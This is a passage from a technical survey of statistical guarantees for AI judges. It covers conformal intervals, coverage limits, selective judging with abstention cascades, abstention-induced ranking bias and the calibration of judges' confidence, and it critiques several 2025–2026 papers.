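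**Preference cycles.** Gupta and Kumar also had the judges compare the summaries in pairs, and looked for cycles in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Only 0.8–4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge and criterion, but 33–67% of articles had at least one. Even a low rate of cycles can affect many articles, because each article has 56 possible groups. If 1% of groups formed cycles independently of each other, 43% of articles would contain one. The extreme cases are more worrying. For one article, 30.4% of Mistral Small's groups formed cycles, more than the 25% that coin flips would produce.

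Gupta and Kumar tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few preferences as possible, but the repaired rankings were not consistently closer to human rankings. A judge that rates each summary separately can never produce a cycle, so an interval around a rating could not have revealed these cycles.

### Judges of images and panels of judges

A valid interval can be too wide to be of much use. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language judges, which grade answers to questions about images, on 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the judges (LLaVA-Critic, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) matched that rating exactly only about a third of the time. For LLaVA-Critic, R2CCP's intervals contained the human rating 90.0% of the time, but their average width was 3.05 out of a possible 4. When Kumar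 and colleagues calibrated each task separately, the width ranged from 2.08 for judgments about aesthetics to 3.50 for questions about infographics.

Rounding the ends of the intervals to whole numbers raised coverage to 98% and the average width to 3.60. After rounding, 68.8% of intervals spanned more than three-quarters of the scale, which means they covered the full range from 1 to 5. Two of the other methods gave this range for every answer.

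The same judge and method produced intervals only 0.68 wide on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions. Kumar and colleagues credit the better-defined task and the cleaner labels, which average the ratings of several people. Both the task and the labels differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The judge matters too. On Polaris, Phi-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with people's ratings, compared with 0.91 for LLaVA-Critic.

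The paper's title refers to tasks on which a judge's ratings correlate relatively well with people's but the intervals are wide. The clearest case is a set of questions about charts, where the correlation is 0.51, the highest of the 14 tasks, and the interval width is 3.08. But even a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variance in human ratings unexplained, so the judge isn't ranking these answers especially well either.

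*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) tests whether several judges do better than one. It builds an interval for each of three judges, takes a weighted average of the endpoints, and then widens or narrows the result using a separate calibration set. The last step is essential because an average of three valid intervals need not be valid. The reported results are disappointing. With R2CCP on coherence, the panel's intervals were 2.44 wide, while the single judges' were 2.30, 2.44 and 2.62. On CosmosQA, one version of the panel covered only 74.0% of human ratings, although Liu's theorem guarantees 90%. The experiments therefore do not show the guarantee holding in practice, and the panel's figures are mostly close to the average of its members'. Kumar and colleagues fed the outputs of all three of their judges into one model and got wider intervals than with Gemini alone (3.14 against 2.85).

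### An average, not a promise about each answer

Statisticians call coverage that holds on average over all items *marginal*. What most users would like is *conditional* coverage, which is 90% for each particular item:

marginal: P(interval contains the label) ≥ 90%

conditional: P(interval contains the label, given item x) ≥ 90%, for every x

Intervals that fail on every Welsh question can have marginal coverage but not conditional coverage. Real judges have a milder version of this problem. In Kumar and colleagues' data, coverage was lowest, at 88.9%, for the answers that people rated 1, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. It was lowest there because the judges rated those answers 0.9 to 2 points too high.

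The distinction matters when someone treats intervals differently according to their width. Gupta and Kumar recommend accepting a verdict if its interval contains at most two ratings, and considering human review if it contains all five. The coverage guarantee doesn't justify this, although they argue that it does. Suppose 80% of a judge's intervals contain the whole scale, so they always include the correct rating, while the other 20% contain at most two ratings and miss the correct one half the time. Overall coverage is 80% + 10% = 90%, as promised, but half of the accepted verdicts have intervals that miss the correct rating. A guarantee for accepted verdicts requires a different method, which the next section describes.

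The variation between calibration sets is easier to manage. Bian and Barber (2023) study it in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*. Vovk derives an exact bound from the binomial distribution, under the slightly stronger assumption that the items are independent draws. With 99 calibration items and a 90% target, the bound implies that 95% of calibration sets lead to long-run coverage of at least about 85%. A company that wants more protection against an unlucky set can label more answers or set a higher target.

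### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every answer

No method can close the gap between marginal and conditional coverage without further assumptions. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

Suppose a method had 90% coverage for every individual answer, whatever the data looked like. The calibration set almost certainly does not contain a given answer x. Now imagine a second world, identical to ours except that the doctors give a 1 to x and to a tiny group of very similar answers. A calibration set drawn in that world would almost always look just like one drawn in ours, so the method has to treat x in nearly the same way in both. In the second world, its set for x must include the rating 1 at least 90% of the time, so the same must be true in ours. The same argument applies to 2, 3, 4 and 5. The set for x must therefore contain at least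 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 of the five ratings on average.

A company could achieve the same result without a judge by reporting the full scale for a random 90% of answers and an empty set for the rest. For outcomes on an unlimited numerical scale, the theorem implies that the intervals have infinite expected length.

Strictly, the theorem applies to items that have zero probability of occurring twice. A written answer has a tiny chance of recurring word for word, but this hardly affects the argument. Assuming that similar answers receive similar ratings changes the argument more, because it rules out the second world. Lei and Wasserman show that, under this assumption, conditional coverage is achievable in the limit as the amount of data grows.

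Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement is feasible: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals that miss at most 0.5% of all items meet it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. But these 99.5% intervals are usually far wider, and they need at least 199 calibration items to exclude any value. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the requirement applies to every conceivable group of that size.

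### Choosing the groups in advance

The solution is to name the groups beforehand. Vovk's version of the method sorts the calibration items into categories and compares each new item only with those in its own category. If the items are exchangeable, coverage holds within each category at any sample size. For the chatbot, the company would calibrate English and Welsh separately.

Each group needs its own labels. If 5% of a 200-item calibration set is in Welsh, the company has ten Welsh answers, and a 90% interval has to extend as far as the judge's largest error on those ten. With fewer than nine answers, the interval would have to include every possible rating. If the company kept dividing the data to protect narrower groups, such as Welsh questions about children's doses, it would soon run out of labels.

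Kumar and colleagues calibrated three groups of visual tasks separately. Compared with a single calibration for all tasks, this reduced the average interval width for the easy group from 3.55 to 2.96. For the hard group, the average width rose from 3.63 to 3.78 and coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. The gain comes mainly from no longer giving easy tasks the wide intervals that hard tasks need.

The categories can also depend on the human label, so that coverage holds separately for answers people rated good and answers they rated bad. This would address the low coverage for answers rated 1. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other partial ways around the impossibility theorem, including methods that balance errors across chosen features of the items instead of fixed groups. All of these methods require someone to decide in advance which groups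 or features matter.

### From single verdicts to a model's average score

Suppose the company has an interval for each of 10,000 answers. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately does not give a 90% confidence interval for the chatbot's average rating. The resulting interval's coverage can be above or below 90%.

The averaged interval is often much too wide. If the judge's average rating is 4 and the margin is 1, the interval runs from 3 to 5 no matter how many answers the company grades. A confidence interval for the mean would narrow as the doctors labelled more answers.

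The averaged interval can also miss the true average. Suppose every answer gets the interval 4 to 5, and the doctors give 90% of the answers a 4 and the other 10% a 1. The intervals cover 90% of the ratings, as promised. But the true average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, which is outside the averaged interval of 4 to 5. Conformal prediction limits how often the intervals miss but not by how much, and an average depends on both. Sheng and colleagues caution against interpreting their intervals as classical confidence intervals.

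Conformal prediction can give an interval for a model's overall score if each model is treated as an item. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this for Elo ratings, which summarise a model's wins and losses against other models. The calibration set consists of models with known human-based ratings, and the error for each model is the gap between that rating and the one derived from the judge. On two collections of human votes, the 90% intervals were 56% narrower on average when the ratings reflected how strongly the judge preferred an answer, rather than only which answer won. The guarantee holds on average over models, and it requires a new model to be exchangeable with the older ones in the calibration set.

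## Can a judge be made to decide only when it is reliable?

A company that relies on individual verdicts can let the judge abstain. In *selective judging*, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the company passes the remaining items to a stronger judge or to people. The company uses its calibration set to choose the threshold so that people agree with the accepted verdicts at a stated rate, such as 90%. Jung and colleagues developed the method for AI judges in *Trust or Escalate*, and three systems from 2026 extend it.

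### Confidence from simulated annotators

The simplest measure of a judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict. Another is a number the judge gives when asked how confident it is. Jung and colleagues found that both overstate how often people agree with the judge. Selective judging depends even more on whether correct verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answers to user instructions, the AUROC of Mistral 7B's probabilities was 0.457, slightly worse than chance.

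Their alternative is to imitate a panel of people. They show the judge five comparisons with one annotator's choices and have it predict that annotator's choice for a new pair. They do this for five annotators and average the predicted probabilities. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the verdict is A, with a confidence of 0.7. This raised the AUROC on AlpacaEval to 0.632 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.642 to 0.723 for GPT-4 Turbo.

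It is less clear that the judge is simulating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips, GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, so most of the gain there seems to come from averaging over several prompts with examples. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, random choices raised AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real choices raised it slightly more, to 0.755.

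### An exact bound on the error rate

Suppose the company fixes a threshold in advance. The judge accepts 200 calibration items at that threshold, and people disagree with 12 of its verdicts. The observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. With k errors among n accepted items, the upper bound is:

upper bound = the largest error rate R at which P(k or fewer errors in n items) ≥ δ

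Here δ is the permitted chance of being wrong, and the probability comes from the binomial distribution. With 12 errors in 200 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 9.5%. If the true error rate were 10%, the company would see 12 or fewer errors only 3.2% of the time, so it can certify a rate below 10% with 95% confidence. With 13 errors it could not, because the chance of seeing 13 or fewer would be 5.7%, which is above the 5% limit. Even with no errors, the company needs at least 29 accepted items to certify a rate below 10%.

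### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The company doesn't know the best threshold in advance. If it tried 100 thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed, a bad one would have many chances to pass by luck. The company could compensate by dividing the 5% among the 100 tests (a Bonferroni correction), but then each test would require much stronger evidence.

Jung and colleagues instead use *fixed sequence testing*. They test the strictest threshold first, such as 0.999, then lower it step by step until one fails, and use the last one that passed. This needs no correction because the procedure can end at a threshold with a true error rate above 10% only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

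Jung and colleagues justify the order by noting that errors tend to increase as the threshold falls. But the guarantee doesn't depend on this. A weak link between confidence and accuracy only lowers the acceptance rate. If a judge's confident verdicts are wrong as often as its other verdicts, the procedure usually stops at once and the judge decides nothing.

The starting threshold does matter. A threshold of 0.999 might accept only five calibration items, which is too few to pass even if all five verdicts are correct, so the procedure would end there. The company can avoid this by using unlabelled answers to choose one that accepts enough items.

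### From cheap judges to strong ones

Jung and colleagues pass undecided items up a cascade of increasingly strong judges, rather than sending them all to people. They set each judge's threshold using only the calibration items that the earlier judges declined. With three judges and a total δ of 10%, each judge gets a δ of 3.3%. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if each judge is within the limit, the cascade is too.

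The proof has a small gap because the labels that determine where the first judge stops also help calibrate the second, so the second judge's calibration labels are not fully independent of that stopping point. The effect is probably small and conservative, since the first judge tends to stop just above a run of difficult items, which makes the second judge's calibration items look harder than they should. Using separate labels for each judge would remove the problem.

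The main results are now mostly of historical interest, since the judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement, to be met with 90% probability, and used 500 calibration items. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade accepted verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and reached 85% agreement in 91.0% of splits. GPT-4 Turbo gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. Accepting a verdict whenever GPT-4 Turbo gave it a probability of at least 85% reached the target agreement in only 0.1% of splits.

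The savings depend on the comparison. When both used five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 43% less than GPT-4 Turbo, but it cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once per pair. A cascade with one simulated annotator cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 Turbo once per pair and still accepted 60.9% of pairs. Abstention also leaves many pairs for people to judge: 368,000 out of a million at an acceptance rate of 63.2%.

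### A high probability or an average

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changes both the confidence measure and the threshold rule. It shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first but 0.2 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, so the judge abstains instead of giving a confident verdict based on position. For Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, this raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.777. Simulated annotators scored 0.600, but that probably understates the performance of the original method, which averages probabilities. Badshah and colleagues instead measured confidence by the majority's share of five votes, which can take only three values.

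At a 10% error limit, the threshold rule adds 0.1 points for each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set and subtracts 0.9 for each incorrect one. It then selects the most lenient threshold with a total of at least one point. With 200 accepted verdicts, the rule allows 19 errors, whereas the exact bound allows 12 at 95% confidence.

SCOPE's rule is more permissive because it aims only to keep the average error rate across calibration sets below 10%, while Jung and colleagues limit how often a calibration set leads to a higher rate. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, Jung and colleagues report that their cascade averaged 90.9% over 1,000 splits, with a minimum of 88.6%, and met the target in 90.8% of splits. They also tried choosing the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate was within the limit, which is close to SCOPE's rule. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this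 met the target in only 47.5% of splits. Badshah and colleagues report average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% at a 10% limit but no success rate. With averages so close to the limit, many splits probably exceeded it.

SCOPE's theorem is also false as stated. The proof treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the threshold has been set, although only the calibration items influenced the threshold. A judge that is wrong 15% of the time at every level of confidence is a counterexample when the error limit is 10%. In about one calibration set in five, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, which is enough for SCOPE to start accepting verdicts. Whatever the threshold, an average of 15% of the accepted verdicts on new items will be wrong, which is above the limit. Under fixed sequence testing with a δ of 5%, this judge would pass with at most 5% of calibration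 sets. The flaw seems to have done little harm in SCOPE's experiments, where confidence was informative and there were 1,000 calibration items.

### Choosing among many answers

Both systems compare two answers at a time, but developers often want a judge to pick the best of many. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* examines choices among 5, 10 and 20 answers. As the number grows, the judge spreads its probability over more answers, and more of them are nearly as good as the best one. High confidence then becomes a less reliable sign that the choice is correct.

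The paper measures this with a *ranking loss*. The loss compares pairs of confidence thresholds, drawn from a set of 20, and is the share of pairs in which the judge agrees with people less often at the stricter threshold. It is 0 if agreement never falls as the threshold rises, and about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, the loss rose from 0.14 with 5 summaries to 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20.

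The proposed solution first uses split conformal prediction to produce a shortlist of, say, three answers, which at least 90% of the time includes the one people prefer. The judge then picks the top answer on the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains. Within the shortlist, Qwen's ranking loss was at most 0.02. Some of this improvement may come from using the lead as the confidence measure, since the losses of 0.14 to 0.34 were based on the top answer's probability.

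If the shortlist and the final choice are each right 90% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Combining them requires that higher confidence mean fewer errors, although neither stage's own guarantee does. The shortlist needs only exchangeability, and the final choice relies on fixed sequence testing. The combination needs the extra assumption because the shortlist contains the preferred answer for 90% of *all* items, whereas the company cares about the *accepted* ones. If the judge accepted half of the items and all the shortlist's misses were among them, the shortlist would fail for 20% of accepted items.

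The paper therefore assumes that shortlist misses become rarer as the judge's lead grows. This held in all six combinations of judge, dataset and number of answers that it reports checking. With Qwen judging ten TL;DR summaries, the shortlist missed the preferred answer for 8.4% of all items, but for only 0.5% of those with a lead of at least 0.8. A company could avoid the assumption by choosing the shortlist's length on separate data and then counting every wrong final choice as an error in the fixed sequence test, even when the preferred answer wasn't on the shortlist.

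With ten answers and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two-stage method accepted 64–72% of items, depending on the dataset, and met the 81% target in 95–97% of splits. The one-stage version with the same confidence measure accepted 50–58% of items and met the target in 72–79% of splits. The paper attributes the difference to the weaker link between confidence and accuracy, but in a valid fixed sequence test, a weaker link should reduce the share of items accepted without making the method miss its target more often.

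The published figures also contradict each other. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the one-stage method's agreement averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, yet it reportedly missed the 81% target in 21% of splits. With that average and spread, it would miss the target in fewer than 10% of splits, whatever the shape of the distribution. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers added answers written by other models to reach 20 and assumed, without asking anyone, that people would still prefer the original favourite. The ranking losses are plausible evidence that shortlists help, but the success rates need replication.

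### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) study pass-or-fail verdicts on factual answers, made without an answer key. If the judge is confident enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again, with a second confidence threshold for the new verdict. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains.

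At a 20% error limit, with Qwen3 8B as both the judge and the evaluated model, this raised the acceptance rate from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Badshah and colleagues credit the evidence, but their control experiment suggests that most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the change of prompt or from having a second chance to pass. Using the second prompt with the evidence left blank raised acceptance there to 57%.

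The guarantee doesn't cover the thresholds they used, because the theorem applies to a pair fixed in advance and they searched up to a million pairs for the one that accepted the most items. When they corrected for the search, the share of items accepted fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. This correction is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items. A company could instead choose a pair using half of its labels and test only that pair on the other half.

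Average error rates stayed within the limit even without the correction, but Badshah and colleagues do not report how often individual splits exceeded the limit. Their labels also came from another model, Qwen2.5 7B, which compared each answer with a reference, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model rather than with people.

The table gives one result for each system. The tasks and error limits differ, so the acceptance rates are not a ranking.

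| System | Task | Error limit | Acceptance rate | Result over repeated splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Jung and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, two answers | 15% | 63% | Within the limit in 91% of splits |
| SCOPE, Llama 3.1 70B | Chatbot Arena, two answers | 10% | 58% | Average error 9.9%, no success rate |
| Localize-Then-Decide, GPT-OSS-120B | Chatbot Arena, ten answers | 19% | 64% | Within the limit in 95% of splits |
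| Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain, Qwen3 8B | NQ-Open, pass or fail | 20% | 82% (5% if corrected for the search) | Average error 18%, no success rate |

### Independent items and ties

The exact bound assumes that calibration items are drawn independently. Comparisons that share a question are not independent, because a judge that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. Badshah and colleagues drew 2,000 comparisons from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, and split them in half at random, so nearly every question must have appeared in both halves. Their results show that a threshold works for new comparisons on questions already used for calibration, but are much weaker evidence that it works for new questions. Keeping all comparisons on a question in the same half would test that better.

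They also left out pairs that people called a tie, which are the hardest for a judge that must choose a winner. Jung and colleagues included ties in their experiment on Auto-J, a benchmark for judges. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on only 63.2% of items there, and the cascade accepted 42.6% of items at a target of 80% agreement. A company whose data contain many ties should expect a lower acceptance rate than the main results suggest.

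### How abstention can distort a comparison

Even if every accepted verdict is correct, selective judging can rank two models in the wrong order. The guarantee covers only accepted items, and a judge may accept different kinds of items for different models.

Suppose models A and B each answer 500 easy and 500 hard questions. The judge decides all the easy ones. On the hard ones, it decides 80% of A's answers but only 20% of B's, perhaps because B's style is less familiar. Assume the answers it decides are otherwise typical.

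| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate, easy questions | 95% | 92% |
| True pass rate, hard questions | 65% | 60% |
| True pass rate, all questions | 80% | 76% |
| Answers the judge decides | 900 | 600 |
| Pass rate among decided answers | 81.7% | 86.7% |

B appears 5 points better, even though it is worse on both kinds of question, because the judge excluded most of the hard questions from B's score.

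A judge's acceptance rate can differ widely between the models it evaluates. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues calibrated the judge Qwen3 14B separately for two evaluated models on HotpotQA. At a 20% error limit, it accepted 86% of its verdicts on Qwen3 8B's answers but only 53% of those on Llama 3.1 70B's. Comparing the two models' pass rates on accepted answers could therefore be misleading.

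Comparisons between two answers have a similar problem, because the judge tends to abstain on close cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs the cascade decided, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. If model A wins most of the clear cases but loses most of the close ones, a win rate based only on decided pairs will overstate how often it wins.

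A company can check how much the missing verdicts could matter by counting them all as failures and then all as passes. In the example, A's true pass rate must be between 73.5% and 83.5%, and B's between 52% and 92%, so the company can't tell which model is better from the accepted verdicts alone. A would be ahead again if the company compared the models only on questions the judge decided for both, but most of those questions would be easy.

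The doctors could recover the true pass rates by grading a random sample of the undecided answers from each model. They would find that about 60% of B's are good. Weighting the decided and undecided answers by their shares gives B a pass rate of 0.6 × 86.7% + 0.4 × 60% = 76%, and the same calculation gives A 80%. Because real judges also make mistakes on the answers they accept, the doctors would need to grade a sample of those as well.

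## What does it mean for a judge to be calibrated, and what follows from it?

Selective judging uses a judge's confidence only to rank verdicts, so it doesn't matter whether the judge gives its best verdicts 99% or 70% confidence. But a company that wants to act on the number itself, for instance to weigh the risk of releasing a bad answer, needs a judge whose confidence matches how often it is right. People usually call such a judge "calibrated", but the word has other meanings in this field.

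### One word, several meanings

*Probability calibration* means that a judge's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. "Calibrating" a judge can also mean mapping its scores onto the human scale, as R2CCP does when it learns that a judge's fluency ratings are almost two points off. The word can also refer to using a calibration set. Fiedler, for example, writes about sharing calibration between two models, which means using one set of human labels to correct the judge's scores for both. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) calls a model calibrated if its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A judge can have any one of these properties without the others.

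This section is about probability calibration. For pass-or-fail grading, the most useful version concerns the probability that an answer is good:

P(answer is good, given that the judge states p) = p, for every p

A judge that satisfies this condition also has calibrated confidence in its verdicts. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration depends on the distribution of answers being judged as well as on the judge.

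### Measuring calibration error

Suppose the doctors label 200 answers, and the judge gives each one a 20%, 70% or 95% chance of being good.

| Stated chance | Answers | Good answers | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points | 5.0 |

The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), is the sum of the last column, which is 9.5 points here.

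Real judges state many different values, so researchers first sort the values into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins affects the ECE because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Putting the 20% and 70% answers in one bin would lower this judge's ECE to 6.5 points, and a single bin for all 200 answers would lower it to 3.5.

Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the measured ECE. With 20 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated judge that states probabilities around 80% would have a measured ECE of about 7 points on average, just by chance. With 200 per bin, it would be about 2 points. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, prefer the Kuiper statistic, which accumulates errors across the whole range of confidence and needs no bins.

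### How overconfident are judges?

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to state their confidence in their JudgeBench verdicts. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral Nemo. Newer judges can do much better on JudgeBench. GPT-6 Astra was wrong in only 2% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, according to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study of a low-cost judge named JEV.

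The same study found severe overconfidence on a different task, detecting hallucinations in 200 general answers without a reference text. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels 56% of the time, while its average confidence was 96%. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the judge GPT-6 Luna was also overconfident when it stated probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. Those probabilities averaged 0.80, but the two authors who labelled the comparisons agreed with its choice only 66% of the time.

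Task difficulty explains part of the variation. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models in general are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A judge that is always very confident will therefore look calibrated on easy data. Radharapu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.7 points for the judge J1-Llama-8B on RewardBench, where judges are usually right, and 26 points on JudgeBench.

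Wrong labels can also make a judge look overconfident. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 appeared to make 32 errors on 240 answers from the HaluEval benchmark. After a person checked the disputed labels without seeing the judges' verdicts, four errors remained.

### Adjusting the probabilities

A company can sometimes get better-calibrated probabilities by asking the judge to state them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two sources of confidence on 490 pairs of answers. In the highest-confidence band, the probability the judge assigned to the letter "A" when choosing averaged 98%, but answer A won only 61% of the time under the dataset's reference labels. When the judge was asked to state a probability, the highest band averaged 88% and A won 76% of the time.

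*Temperature scaling* adjusts probabilities with a single parameter, T, which the company fits to its labels:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

With T = 2, the judge's 20%, 70% and 95% become 33%, 60% and 81%, and its ECE falls from 9.5 points to 3.5. But a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, which doesn't necessarily correct the average. Here the judge's average probability falls from 72.5% to 65.5%, while the true pass rate is 69%. *Platt scaling* adds a second parameter that moves all the log-odds up or down, which corrects the average on the calibration set.

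Afrin and Shihab tested how many labels this takes, using eight small judges on eight tasks. With 16 labelled answers from the target task, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse in only 9% of cases. These judges started with an average ECE of 39 points, so almost any sensible adjustment would have helped. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, temperatures fitted to a few dozen items per task improved JEV's probabilities on HaluEval but worsened them on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

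*Isotonic regression* fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. In Landesberg's data, the share of wins for answer A was 12%, 41%, 53%, 46% and 76% in successive bands of stated probability. Isotonic regression would merge the third and fourth bands, which are out of order, and give both a value of about 50%. It is more flexible than temperature scaling, but it needs more labels because it learns many values instead of one or two.

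None of these adjustments can improve the order of a judge's verdicts. Afrin and Shihab and Landesberg both prove that a strictly increasing curve leaves every ranking unchanged, and isotonic regression can only add ties. Recalibration therefore won't help a selective judge decide more items at the same error rate.

### Repeated sampling and internal signals

Another approach is to run the judge ten times with some randomness and use the share of votes for the winner as its confidence. Radharapu and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the judge. On human preferences, voting reduced Qwen 32B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 19 points to 7, but it raised J1-Llama-8B's from 19 to 31. A judge with a systematic bias can make the same mistake in all ten runs, which gives a wrong answer high confidence.

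They also trained a small linear model, called a probe, to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. On tasks with objective answers, the probes had an ECE of 2 to 8 points for the six judges in the main comparison and needed about a tenth of the computation that voting does. On RewardBench, they underestimated the chance that a verdict was right, with an ECE of 7 to 19 points. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so a company can't build one for a judge it can only reach through an API.

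### Training a judge on the spread of preferences

If 70% of people prefer answer B, a judge trained on majority labels learns only that B is better. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train judges to state the 70%. They compare two ways to spend 50,000 labels. One is to collect ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs of answers and train the judge to reproduce the share that favours B. The other is to collect a single label for each of 50,000 pairs and use reinforcement learning with this reward:

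reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability that B is better, and y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. The judge's average reward is highest when it states the true probability. For example, when 70% of people prefer B, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The judge can therefore learn how opinion is split even with only one label per pair.

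The table shows results for two small models on 1,000 test pairs. Agreement is with the majority label.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: ECE | Gemma: agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B: ECE | Qwen: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after reasoning | 8.7 | 79% | 16.9 | 72% |
| Share of 30 votes | 13.7 | 79% | 20.8 | 73% |
| Temperature scaling | 8.3 | 81% | 15.3 | 74% |
| Training, ten labels per pair | 9.7 | 83% | 13.4 | 83% |
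| Training, one label per pair | 8.8 | 87% | 10.2 | 86% |

Training with one label per pair did best overall, probably because it covered ten times as many different pairs. It also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. But temperature scaling gave slightly better calibration for Gemma.

A bigger limitation is that the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the table measures calibration to a simulated population. But Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 items with human labels, and Gemma agreed with the majority label 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. They report only agreement and related scores for that test, so it is unclear whether the judges' probabilities match the spread of human opinion.

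Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train a judge on human labels, with five annotators per item on two of their datasets. Five votes give only a rough estimate of how opinion is split. If the true split is 70 to 30, the observed share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. They therefore train the judge against the least favourable distribution close to the observed one, and report that it matches people better than a judge trained on majority labels.

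### What calibrated probabilities are good for

Calibrated probabilities let a company weigh costs. Suppose releasing a bad answer costs 10 and withholding a good one costs 1. The company should release an answer only if its chance of being good is above 10/11, or about 91%. The judge in the first table gives half of the answers a 95% chance of being good, so the company would release them. But only 85% of them are good, so releasing one costs 1.5 on average, while withholding it costs 0.85.

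If a judge is calibrated on the target data, the average of its stated probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the true pass rate. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that the error in this average can never exceed the true calibration error. The judge needs to be calibrated on the target data because calibration can disappear when the questions or the evaluated model change.

To estimate the pass rate, the company has to average the probabilities instead of counting pass verdicts. If it corrected the judge's three values to 35%, 65% and 85%, the average across all answers would be 69%, which is the true rate in the example. Counting every answer above 50% as a pass would give 80%.

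### Calibrated but uninformative

If 69% of answers are good, a judge that assigns every answer a 69% probability of being good is perfectly calibrated. Its average is also correct, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones. That ability is called *discrimination*, and ECE doesn't measure it. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad), reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The miscalibrated judge in the first table has a Brier score of 0.188, which is better than the constant judge's 0.214, even though its ECE is 9.5 points and the constant judge's is zero.

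The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, so it can't settle which model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on answering questions and describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, ahead of the more accurate Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both had a Brier score of 0.103 and Opus was consistently underconfident.

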